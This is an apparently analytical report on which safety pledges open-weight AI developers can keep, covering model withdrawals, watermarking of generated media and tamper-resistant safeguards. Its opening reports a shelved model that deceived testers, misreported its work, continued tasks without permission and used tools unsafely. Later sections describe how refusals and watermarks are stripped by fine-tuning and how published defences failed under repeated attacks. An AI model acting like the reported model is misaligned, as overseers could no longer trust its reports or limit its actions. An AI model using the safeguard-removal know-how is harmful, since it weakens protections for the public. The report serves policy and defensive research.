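OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's tests and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work. According to Mint, the model had become less likely to slack off on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised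 behaviour.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before users had the model, so an open releaser could have done the same. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI had committed to blocking launches over problems such as dishonesty, even when it couldn't measure them perfectly. The cancellation is consistent with that commitment, which any developer could adopt and keep. But cancelling a release doesn't necessarily mean that staff stop using or training the model, or that the company will never release it. A developer that means to rule out internal use, further training or a later release has to state that in its pledge.

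### Finding faults during a hosted stage

The problems with GPT-4o and Fable 5 both became known within about three days of launch. An open-weight developer that hosted a model for two weeks before publishing its weights would have time to find a fault like GPT-4o's while it could still replace the model for everyone. After the rollback, OpenAI said it planned to let some users opt in to an early "alpha" test of certain updates. An open-weight developer could run the same kind of test on its own service.

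Fable 5 is weaker evidence for this approach because its problem was a way around the safeguards, which anyone who publishes a model's weights should expect anyway. Two quick discoveries also don't show that most faults are found quickly.

### The withdrawal of WizardLM-2

Microsoft deleted an open-weight model within hours of publishing it in April 2024, but too late to stop it from spreading. A team at Microsoft Research Asia announced three WizardLM-2 models on 15 April, and WizardLM's launch post linked to the weights on Hugging Face. Microsoft then removed the models from Hugging Face and GitHub. In a 16 April apology quoted by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" required toxicity testing because it hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the new process. A news report quoted on Slashdot says Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve models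 before publication and tests whether they can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content.

By the time Microsoft deleted the models, several people had downloaded them and uploaded copies to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The hosting company OctoAI had also started to serve the largest one. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the Mistral model that Microsoft had fine-tuned, according to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Anyone searching for copies by the name WizardLM-2 could have missed it. OctoAI ran its own toxicity test, a check that Microsoft had skipped.

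More than two years later, in June 2026, the largest model was still on sale. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, listed it at $0.62 per million tokens on its page *WizardLM-2 8x22B*. The listing doesn't show how many people used the model, but Microsoft's deletion clearly hadn't ended its use.

None of these reports describes serious harm from WizardLM-2, and a missed toxicity test doesn't mean the model was dangerous. Microsoft's two failures should be judged differently, however. It could have kept its rule to test models before publishing them, and broke it through an ordinary mistake. But once the model was published, no amount of care would have let Microsoft recover the copies.

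### What three million downloads mean

Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month, or about 100,000 a day. If a model reaches that rate at launch and its developer finds a fault on day 30, people and automated systems will already have downloaded it about 3 million times. Even if the developer withdrew the model after six hours, there would already have been about 25,000 downloads.

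The 3 million downloads don't correspond to 3 million users, partly because some servers download the files again each time they restart. The following example uses invented proportions to estimate the number of users from downloads.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Downloads by day 30 | 3,000,000 |
| Remove the 80% that are automatic repeats | 600,000 |
| Count people and organisations, at three downloads each | 200,000 |
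| Keep the quarter that still run the model | 50,000 |
| Count users, if 100 of these are companies with 10,000 customers each | About 1,050,000 |

Here, 50,000 people and organisations run the model, but about 95% of its users reach it through 100 companies. The developer should contact those companies first, since persuading them to drop or correct the model would protect most users. The developer probably couldn't identify a criminal with a private copy, who would be among the other 49,900. It also couldn't check most of the proportions in the table, so it shouldn't present a download count as an estimate of how many people a fault affects.

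Withdrawal still slows the spread of a faulty model. Suppose the developer takes down its download page on day 30, and unofficial copies attract a tenth of the previous traffic. Over the next 60 days there would be 600,000 downloads instead of 6 million. Most of the people this protects have no particular interest in the fault and would have chosen the model because it was easy to find. Servers that fetch the files automatically would stop working, which might alert their operators to the problem. People who want the model because of the fault could still download an unofficial copy.

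A developer that withdraws a model should leave a notice on the download page explaining what is wrong. If it deletes the page, people who look for the model may find only unofficial copies with no warning.

### Corrected versions

Publishing a corrected version may help current users more than withdrawing the old one, but only if they install it. In the example above, if 70% of the 50,000 people and organisations running the model installed the correction within a month, 15,000 would still have the faulty version.

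Some people who downloaded a model's weights may never hear that the developer has released a corrected version, or may run the model on machines that are not connected to the internet. A hospital might need to repeat its own tests before changing models. A company that has fine-tuned the old weights would have to fine-tune the new ones and check that its product still works.

Correcting the original model doesn't correct its derivatives. The maker of each derivative has to fix the inherited fault or rebuild from the corrected weights, and some makers will have stopped maintaining theirs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that when many applications depend on a few base models, a shared flaw can make them fail in related ways.

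Releasing a corrected version achieves more when the fault harms the people who run the model than when it helps them harm others. A clinic whose model gives wrong drug doses has a strong reason to install the new version, while a criminal whose model is unusually good at writing malware has a reason to keep the old one. A developer therefore cannot keep a promise to stop deliberate misuse by correcting downloaded copies, but it can keep a weaker form of a promise to correct accidental faults in them, by supplying a fix that many users will want.

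A developer can make adoption of corrected weights more likely by numbering its versions clearly, explaining what changed and giving large hosts the new weights before it announces the fault. It could also sign contracts that require those hosts to install safety updates within a set time. These steps would help the hosts' customers but wouldn't affect private copies.

### When a released model exceeds its threshold

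A developer may publish the weights of a model it considers safe and later learn that the model exceeds its risk threshold. The commitment in Seoul IV not to deploy such a model no longer helps, because the weights are already public.

Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework calls for "ecosystem-level responses" if a model enters the red zone after publication, but doesn't set out a procedure. It cites proposals for developers to prepare emergency plans. Preparing such a plan before publication is sensible, because the developer would otherwise have to work out whom to warn while people were already using the model.

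#### Warning people

Attackers can learn from a public warning which model to download and what it can do. If the danger is a cyberattack, the developer should usually tell governments, software companies and likely victims privately, then publish the warning after giving them a short time to prepare. A long delay would leave hosts and ordinary users unaware that they were running a dangerous model.

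The developer also has to decide how urgent the danger is. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, by four criteria:

- how far they take the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack they help with;
- how easily someone can turn them into an attack;
- how easily someone can find or obtain them.

An open releaser could use the same criteria to decide how quickly to issue a warning. The last two criteria will often score high once someone has posted a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic also says it will immediately start deploying preliminary mitigations against the most severe jailbreaks, a promise an open releaser can make only for its own service.

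#### Helping defenders

If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use it to search widely used programs and send the results to the programs' maintainers. The developer can also offer the maintainers staff or computing power. This works best if the maintainers can fix the flaws before attackers find them, and if the organisations that use the software install the fixes.

Biological risks are harder to reduce this way because no software update can fix the underlying weakness. The framework mentions one possible defence, requiring companies that make DNA to order to check the sequences customers request. The developer could support such checks but couldn't introduce them by itself, and new rules might take years. This is a good reason to leave a larger safety margin for biological risks before publishing a model's weights.

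#### Holding back the next model

The developer fully controls whether it releases the next model. It can delay the release until it understands why its earlier tests missed the danger, and it can apply the improved tests to the new model.

The developer could undermine this safeguard by treating its own mistaken release as the baseline and arguing that an equally dangerous successor adds no risk. DeepSeek's tiers, for example, could make such a successor easier to approve. An auditor should therefore check whether the developer would still consider the new model acceptable if it had never published the old one.

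## Watermarking pledges and open image and audio generators

A developer can't recall an image or speech generator after publishing it, but it can try to make the generator's output recognisable. The White House commitments include a promise to do this for audio and images. How much of that promise a developer can keep after publishing the weights depends on where it puts the watermark and how long the watermark lasts in other people's copies of the generator.

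### The parts of the pledge

The White House text combines several duties and allows companies to use a watermark (a signal hidden in the content), a provenance record (attached information about the content's origin), or both.

| Duty | When other people run the generator | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mark audio and images, or attach a provenance record | Works only if their copy still adds the mark or record | Can be kept in a weaker form |
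| Include an identifier of the service or model | Disappears if the mark does, and a derivative may carry its parent's identifier | Can be kept in a weaker form |
| Offer a tool to determine whether the company's system made something | Can recognise marked content but not unmarked content | Can be kept in a weaker form |
| Work with other companies on a shared technical framework | Doesn't depend on the copies | Can be kept |

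The pledge excludes content that people can easily tell from reality, and content designed to be recognisable as a company's AI output, such as an assistant's default voice. It also covers only systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark. This second limit suits companies that publish their models' weights, because they cannot add a watermark to model copies that people have already downloaded.

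The phrase "their publicly available systems" creates a loophole. A company that publishes only weights could argue that the apps other people build with them aren't its systems, so it has nothing to mark. It would then comply with the wording of the pledge, but the images other people generate on their own computers would be no easier to recognise as AI-generated.

### Three places for a mark

Some marks are visible or audible, such as a logo in the corner of a picture or a spoken disclaimer. Others are machine-readable, meaning software can detect them even if people can't. A developer can add a machine-readable mark after generation, during sampling or through the weights.

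#### After generation

The simplest method is to write a note into the file's metadata, the text stored alongside the picture. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) points out that people can easily edit or delete metadata and social media platforms often strip it automatically. An industry standard called C2PA adds a cryptographic signature, which lets others check who wrote the record and whether anyone has changed it. This makes the record harder to forge but no harder to delete. A developer also can't safely include its private signing key in a public download, because anyone could then sign any image in its name.

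Software can also hide a watermark in the pixels of a finished image, as the original open-source release of the image generator Stable Diffusion did. But the watermarking step was separate from the model, and users could turn it off by changing one line of code (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023, *The Stable Signature*).

A company that hosts its generator can also use fingerprinting. It computes a short code from each image it produces, stores the codes, and later checks whether a suspect image matches one. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't do this for downloaded copies because it never sees the images they produce.

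#### During sampling

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate sampling program picks one. The program can use a secret key to favour certain tokens slightly. A reader wouldn't notice, but a detector with the key can count how often the favoured tokens appear. Image generators called diffusion models gradually turn random noise into a picture, so a developer can hide a pattern in the starting noise.

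Anyone who downloads a model can choose a different sampling program. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, say this means most advances in text watermarking don't apply to open models.

#### In the weights

A developer can instead adjust the weights so that the model's normal output carries the mark. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) treats this as the key requirement for watermarking an open language model. A mark in the weights stays with the model by default, whatever software people use to run it. Users can still change the weights, so the mark's usefulness depends on how well it survives those changes.

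### How Stable Signature works

Stable Signature, which researchers at Meta and two French institutions published in 2023, was an early method for putting an image watermark in a model's weights. It works with latent diffusion models, which create a compressed representation of an image and then turn it into pixels with a component called a decoder. Stable Signature changes only the decoder.

1. Developers train two neural networks together. One hides a message of 48 bits (zeros and ones) in ordinary images, and the other, called the extractor, reads it back. During training, software crops and compresses the images so that the extractor learns to cope with such changes.
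2. They discard the first network and adjust the extractor so that the bits it reads from unmarked images behave like coin flips.
3. They choose a 48-bit signature for the image generator.
4. They fine-tune the decoder until the extractor reads this signature in the images it produces. The training also penalises visible differences from the original decoder's images.
5. To check a suspect image, they run the extractor and count how many of the 48 bits match the signature.

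Fine-tuning the decoder takes about a minute on one graphics processor and uses fewer than 500 images. Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on an image generator with 2.2 billion parameters. They set the detector to wrongly flag only one unmarked image in a billion. It then detected 99% of the generator's unaltered images, 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their size, and 65% of those that were cropped, brightened and compressed.

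#### The chance of a false match

Suppose the detector flags an image if at least 41 of its 48 bits match the signature. Each bit of an unmarked image has a 50% chance of matching, so there are 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) equally likely readings.

A reading with exactly 41 matches has seven mismatches, and there are 73,629,072 ways to choose which seven bits are wrong. Adding the readings with six or fewer mismatches gives 87,825,941. The chance that an unmarked image passes is therefore:

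87,825,941 ÷ 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 0.00000031

If the detector requires 41 matches, the chance of a false match is about 3 in 10 million. Requiring only 40 would raise it to about 17 in 10 million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps the chance below one in a million.

A platform that received a billion unmarked images a day would wrongly flag about 312 of them. Fernandez and colleagues compare this kind of test with detectors that look for traces generators leave by accident. The best such detector they knew of would wrongly flag 10 million images a day and find only half of the generated ones.

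The calculation applies only to images that never had the mark. If someone removes the signature from a generated image, about 24 bits should match by chance, as with an ordinary photograph, so the detector can't tell the two apart.

#### Tracing users

Stable Signature can also give each user a copy of the generator with a different signature. In a test with 100,000 possible users, the researchers identified the right one for 98% of unaltered images. The threshold has to rise with the number of signatures, because each one is another chance for a false match. With 1,000 signatures, it rises from 41 to 44.

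A developer that posts the same file for everyone can't use the model's signature to trace users, because every copy has the same one. A developer that approves each download could give each recipient a version with its own signature. This might show whose copy was leaked, but not who used the leaked copy.

### How long marks in weights last

Fernandez and colleagues tried to remove the signature by training the decoder further, and found that the images deteriorated before the signature became much weaker. But someone who had the original, unmarked decoder could use it to erase the mark from an image with little visible damage. The researchers considered this a strong assumption because a developer doesn't have to publish the original. However, they had started from a decoder that open-source generators already used, so an attacker could have downloaded it. A developer that wants the mark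 to last should train its own decoder and never publish the unmarked version.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) later reported in *Stable Signature is Unstable* that a different way of fine-tuning the generator removed the watermark while preserving image quality.

#### Evidence from language models

Researchers have measured the durability of watermarks in weights more systematically for language models than for image and audio generators. The White House pledge doesn't cover text, so these results are only indirect evidence about the images and audio it does cover.

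Gloaguen and colleagues put five kinds of watermark into the weights of Meta's Llama 2 7B and then modified the model in common ways. For each version, they generated 100 texts of 200 tokens and counted how many the detector recognised. They allowed the detector to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts.

| Change to the model | Marked texts detected, from the weakest to the strongest watermark |
|---|---|
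| None | 81–99% |
| Compression to 8 or 4 bits per weight | 76–100% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics | 18–87% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text | 9–48% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text | 10–29% |

Compression barely affected the watermarks, probably because compression is designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on general text did much more damage. The detection rate for the weakest watermark fell to 9%, barely above the detector's 5% false positive rate.

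The researchers chose these changes because people make them for ordinary reasons, such as adapting a model to a new task. Someone can therefore remove a mark without meaning to or even knowing it was there. A developer that promised to ensure its model's output was marked could fail to keep that promise even if every user acted in good faith.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that the watermark in GPT-2, a small older model, survived fine-tuning better when they increased the watermarked training from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the increase raised the share of texts the detector recognised from 66% to 91%. After fine-tuning on general text, the improvement was smaller, from 73% to 84%. The researchers warn that this much training would be expensive for larger models.

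*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) improves on GaussMark, an earlier method that adds a little random noise to some of a model's weights. The noise serves as a secret key, and the detector checks whether a text shows its influence. MarkTune then trains the model to make this influence easier to detect, while keeping the model's text close to human writing or to the output of a stronger model.

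In tests on two models and two writing tasks, the detector recognised 93–98% of MarkTune's texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 62–79% for GaussMark. It still recognised about 85% of MarkTune's texts after light paraphrasing, but only about 26% after heavier paraphrasing. Zhao and colleagues report that the mark also kept "substantial detection power" after 1,500 steps of LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This result doesn't show that MarkTune would survive full fine-tuning, which did far more damage in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests.

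*OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a similar detection rate, 92% at a false-positive rate of 1%, for another mark held in a language model's weights. The marked version of Llama 3 8B lost at most 0.43 percentage points on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. Developers can therefore add such marks without making their models much less useful.

A false-positive rate of 1% is still high for many purposes. If a school checked 10,000 essays that students had written themselves, it would wrongly flag about 100. The image detector in the earlier example would wrongly flag about one unmarked image in 3 million, so the detection rates for text and images aren't directly comparable.

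### How many image generators mark their output

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators and found machine-readable marks in the output of 19 (38%). The share varied greatly by distribution method.

| Type of generator | Tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own service, running its own model | 10 | 8 |
| Apps that use another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 |
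| Open models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Apps that use other developers' models under their own brand | 15 | 3 |

These figures include generators that marked only some of their images. Twelve of the 19 used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark (one used both).

Stability AI signed the White House commitments in September 2023. Its hosted service, DreamStudio, marked its images, and the company uses an open-source watermarking library with some of its models. But the researchers found no mark in images from three of its open Stable Diffusion models, which they ran through Hugging Face's web interface. They also failed to find the library's watermark in many apps built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which also releases open models. The app makers may have deliberately removed the watermarking step or never included it.

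Visible marks were even rarer. Nine of the 50 generators added one, and five of those let users remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription.

The study could have missed some watermarks. The researchers generated as few as two images with each generator, and they could detect an invisible watermark only if its developer had published a detector. Meta, for example, said it added an invisible watermark to its images but hadn't shared a way to read it. Any developer could release a detector, whether or not it publishes weights, and the White House pledge explicitly asks for one.

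### Speech generators and VibeVoice

A speech watermark can be a faint signal that a neural network adds to the sound wave. Developers train this network together with a detector. The training rewards the detector for finding the signal after software has compressed the recording or added noise, and penalises audible changes. Some detectors score each short stretch of a recording separately, which can help them find a few seconds of synthetic speech in a real interview.

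As with images, a developer can add a watermark to audio in a separate step or train the generator to produce watermarked audio. The separate step works well on a company's own servers, but people who download the generator can skip that step.

Microsoft published VibeVoice, an open speech model, on 25 August 2025. According to *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025), the model can turn a script into as much as 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. The Decoder reported that each audio file included an audible disclaimer and a digital watermark. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio* gave "This segment was generated by AI" as an example of the disclaimer.

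Microsoft had removed the model's text-to-speech code from GitHub by 5 September, eleven days after the release. The project's GitHub page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), says the company had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The page doesn't describe the misuse or say whether the recordings still had their marks.

Microsoft withdrew the code but not all of the weights. Its Hugging Face page for the smaller version, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, still listed the weight files in August 2026. The larger version no longer appears in the list of models on GitHub, but another user has uploaded a copy under the title *VibeVoice*, with Microsoft's original description.

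That description says Microsoft built the disclaimer and an inaudible watermark into all generated audio. It also says Microsoft logged requests to look for patterns of abuse and would publish statistics every quarter. The company could log requests only on its own servers.

The description doesn't specify whether the marks come from the weights or from the code around them. If the code adds them, people could get unmarked speech by running the weights with different software. Removing the official code might make this more common, because new users would have to rely on versions that other people maintain. An auditor could check by running the weights with the most widely used software and testing the recordings for both marks.

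Microsoft signed the White House commitments, but it's unclear whether they cover VibeVoice. The scope clause compares new models with the best existing ones, and its examples are text and image models.

### Promising a default or a result

A developer that publishes its model weights can promise to release a generator that watermarks its output by default, because it can build and test the watermark before release. An auditor can then download the generator, run it unchanged and look for the watermark.

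"By default" still needs a definition. Without one, a company could include a watermarking script that users have to install themselves and claim to have kept the promise. The clause should require the mark to appear when someone runs the weights with standard software and changes nothing. A mark built into the weights is the most reliable way to meet this requirement, because it doesn't depend on app makers adding a step.

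If a developer promises to ensure that all of a model's output is marked, the promise covers every image that anyone makes with any copy of the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai co-wrote, lists the "absence of enforceable AI content labeling" among the misuse risks of open release. It warns that people can remove labels even when the developer has built them into the weights.

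| Invented clause | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We will publish our image generator with marking on by default" | Can be kept | The developer does this before release |
| "We will mark every image that our own service produces" | Can be kept | The developer runs the service |
| "We will publish how well our mark survives compression and a stated amount of fine-tuning" | Can be kept | The developer can test its own copy |
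| "We will ensure that all images from our models carry a mark" | Can be kept in a weaker form | The developer can supply a default mark but can't make others keep it |
| "We will ensure that nobody can remove our mark" | Cannot be kept | Whoever has the weights can change them |

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of generative AI systems, including open-source ones, to mark their output in a machine-readable form from August 2026. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, this duty falls on whoever provides a finished system, such as an app, not on a developer that supplies only the model.

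A developer that publishes weights can make this duty easier for app makers to meet by building a mark into the model. The Act requires marks to be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". A voluntary pledge that borrowed this phrase should also name the tests a mark has to pass. Otherwise, a company could call almost any weakness technically unavoidable.

Fernandez and colleagues warn that someone who obtains the extractor can remove watermarks more easily and can add them to real photographs. A developer should therefore keep the extractor private and let people submit images to a detection tool on its own servers, which the White House pledge allows. A detected mark suggests that the model made the image, but not that the company approved it. If the tool finds no mark, it should report "no mark found" rather than "not AI-generated", because the image could have come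 from a copy of the model that no longer adds the mark.

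## Removable refusal training and tamper-resistant safeguards

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals as well as its watermark, and removing refusals usually takes much less training. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. If they succeed, a developer could publish a model's weights and still keep some pledges about risk, because every copy would include the safeguards.

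### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

A developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests after the model has learned most of its facts. During pretraining, the longest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and picks up chemistry, biology and programming. The developer then trains it on examples of harmful requests followed by refusals, or rewards it for refusing. This changes how the model responds to such requests, but the facts stay in the weights, so someone who removes the refusal training doesn't have to teach the model anything. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier researchers who called this kind of change a "wrapper" on top of capabilities that the model still has.

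A model that was never trained on dangerous information can't supply it, even after its refusal training is removed. An attacker would have to find suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more time, money and expertise than removing refusals.

In May 2026, the Financial Times tested how easily people can remove a model's refusals. According to its report, carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, removing them from Meta's Llama 3.3 took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware. The newspaper and Alice, an AI safety group, found that altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, but the tests did not show whether the responses would have helped an attacker. The maker of one publicly available tool said people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models,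 which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These figures are his own, and downloads overstate the number of users.

Google told the newspaper that removable safeguards were "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its models before launch. A person close to Meta pointed to the assessments that the company's framework requires before release. Neither company claimed that its models' refusals would survive tampering.

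Users can also weaken refusals by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's safety training.

### A definition with two numbers

A claim that a safeguard is "tamper-resistant" means little unless it states how much tampering the safeguard withstands. A definition that a pledge could use is:

*A safeguard holds at budget B if no modification costing at most B lifts the harmful capability above threshold T.*

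The budget B can be measured in money, computing time or training steps. (A training step is one adjustment of the weights, made after processing a small batch of examples.) T is a score on a test of the harmful capability. A modification is any change to the weights, including fine-tuning, merging and direct edits.

In symbols, let W be the released weights, c(m) the cost of a modification m, and H(m(W)) the modified model's score on the test. The safeguard holds at B if:

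H(m(W)) ≤ T for every m with c(m) ≤ B

The cheapest modification that pushes the score above T sets the safeguard's breaking cost. The safeguard holds at any budget below that cost.

Suppose T is 50% and a developer tries three modifications, with these invented results:

| Modification | Cost | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 26% |
| Short fine-tuning run | $50 | 31% |
| Longer run | $400 | 44% |
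| Longer run with specialist data | $20,000 | 63% |

The safeguard fails at a budget of $20,000. Tests can't prove that it holds at $400, because that is a claim about every possible modification within that budget, and the developer tried only two. If an outsider later reaches 55% for $100, that result will show that the safeguard never held at $400, even though the developer reported its tests honestly.

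Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, recommend narrower claims about safeguards, like the ratings on some household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, similarly define resistance as the number of training updates that the fastest attack in a stated family needs to succeed. An auditor can check such a claim, but it gives no assurance about attacks outside that family, which an attacker is free to use.

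A developer who claims that a model's safeguards resist tampering also has to show that the model is still useful. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that overwriting a model with noise would make it very tamper-resistant but worthless. The developer should therefore report the model's scores on ordinary tasks alongside the claim.

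### Who would set the budget

Signatories of the Seoul commitments promise to keep a model's risks below thresholds. For an open release, that promise would become: "No modification costing at most B will raise our published model's score above T on this test." The commitments include setting thresholds, which provide T, but don't mention a spending limit B. Without B, the promise covers every attacker, including one rich enough to train a dangerous model from scratch.

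A developer that sets its own budget B has a reason to pick a figure its safeguard already meets. A government body that studies likely attackers, such as AISI, would be a better choice to set it. The developer could then run its pre-release tampering tests against that budget. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing, a much larger budget than most research on safeguards uses.

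B should reflect the best-funded group that might share its work, not the typical attacker. Suppose a thousand people would each spend up to $100 to remove a safeguard, and one team would spend up to $50,000. If removing it costs $20,000, the team can do so and post the altered model, which the other thousand can then get for free.

B also needs a date, because copies of the weights last while computing gets cheaper. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates the effect using estimates from Epoch AI. Better hardware alone cuts the cost of a given amount of training by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If training methods also keep improving at their past rate, the combined factor is about 4.2. A safeguard that must hold for three years against an attacker with $10,000 would have to cost about $27,000 to break today at the slower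 rate and $740,000 at the faster one. The faster rate is uncertain because training methods tend to improve in jumps.

The cost of training a similar model from scratch limits what any safeguard can achieve, since an attacker wouldn't pay more than that to break it. This limit falls over time. The post puts the original training cost of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, at about $10 million, and calculates that it would drop below $100,000 in about four years at the faster rate.

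### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues developed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Developers first scramble how a finished model processes text on hazardous topics, then repeatedly simulate attacks. In each round, the software fine-tunes the model for 64 steps to restore the hazardous knowledge, measures how well this worked, and adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack would work less well. Another part of the training preserves the model's other abilities.

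Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. This table gives the results for biosecurity, measured with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. LLMU and RMU are two earlier methods for removing knowledge from a finished model.

| Safeguard | Biosecurity score before attacks | Average biosecurity score after attacks | General knowledge before attacks |
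|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR kept most of its protection, but the model's general knowledge fell by 12.6 percentage points here, and by 10.6 on average across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A developer competing with other open models would be reluctant to accept that loss. TAR also did little to preserve refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

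#### What outside testers found

An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps, while the current version claims "hundreds". Qi and colleagues published the first version of their re-tests between those two versions, in December 2024.

Qi and colleagues examined TAR and RepNoise, a defence for Llama 2 7B meant to turn the model's internal handling of harmful material into noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated that attack five times, changing only the random order of the examples. In two of the settings they tried, the worst of the five runs made the model almost as harmful as one without the defence. TAR also failed when they repeated its developers' 1,000-step attacks with different random choices.

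Small changes to the training software, the attack settings or the format of the test questions altered the results too. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the defences may still make attacks harder in some cases. But an attacker can repeat an attack until it works, so a safeguard's worst result is a better measure of its strength than its average result.

Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. Research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best independently confirmed result they know of is several hundred steps. Part of this gap is a difference in units, because each step processes several examples. The attacks on TAR used batches of 32 or 64, so 300 steps would cover 9,600 or 19,200 examples. TAR's original claim was 5,000 steps, however, so the difference in units doesn't explain why it exceeds the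 confirmed result.

### Unlearning

LLMU and RMU are examples of unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to remove hazardous knowledge. Both methods seem to work very well before any attack, bringing Llama 3's biosecurity score close to chance while lowering its general knowledge score by less than two points. But attacks using short training runs restored most of the hazardous knowledge, which suggests that unlearning hadn't really removed it.

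Other unlearning methods have the same weakness. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods. They conclude that unlearning tends to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, because it had been the most tamper-resistant method of this kind in earlier comparisons. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard without noticing.

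### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start. Using a list of terms common in papers on dangerous biology, they flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents. For the final stage of training, they used a more selective filter, in which a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless. Running the filters took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

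The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filters. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered topics, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as much training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

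#### Where filtering helps

Filtering training data seems to work best for specialised knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that it did not consistently protect against toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, neither of which depends on precise facts. Casper and colleagues report that an attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective, and that it is unclear whether filtering can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computer systems. A pledge that covers both biological and cyber risks may therefore need different safeguards for each.

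Filtering could also have side effects that standard tests miss. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model trained without dangerous material could be "naive" and fail to recognise malicious requests. This could make the model less safe for ordinary users, though it matters little once an attacker has removed the refusals.

#### Harmful material in the prompt

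A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

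How much this helps an attacker is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. But a model could search thousands of papers and combine what it finds. Human experts are better than novices at this kind of search, and the same may be true of models that know the subject. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this with large models.

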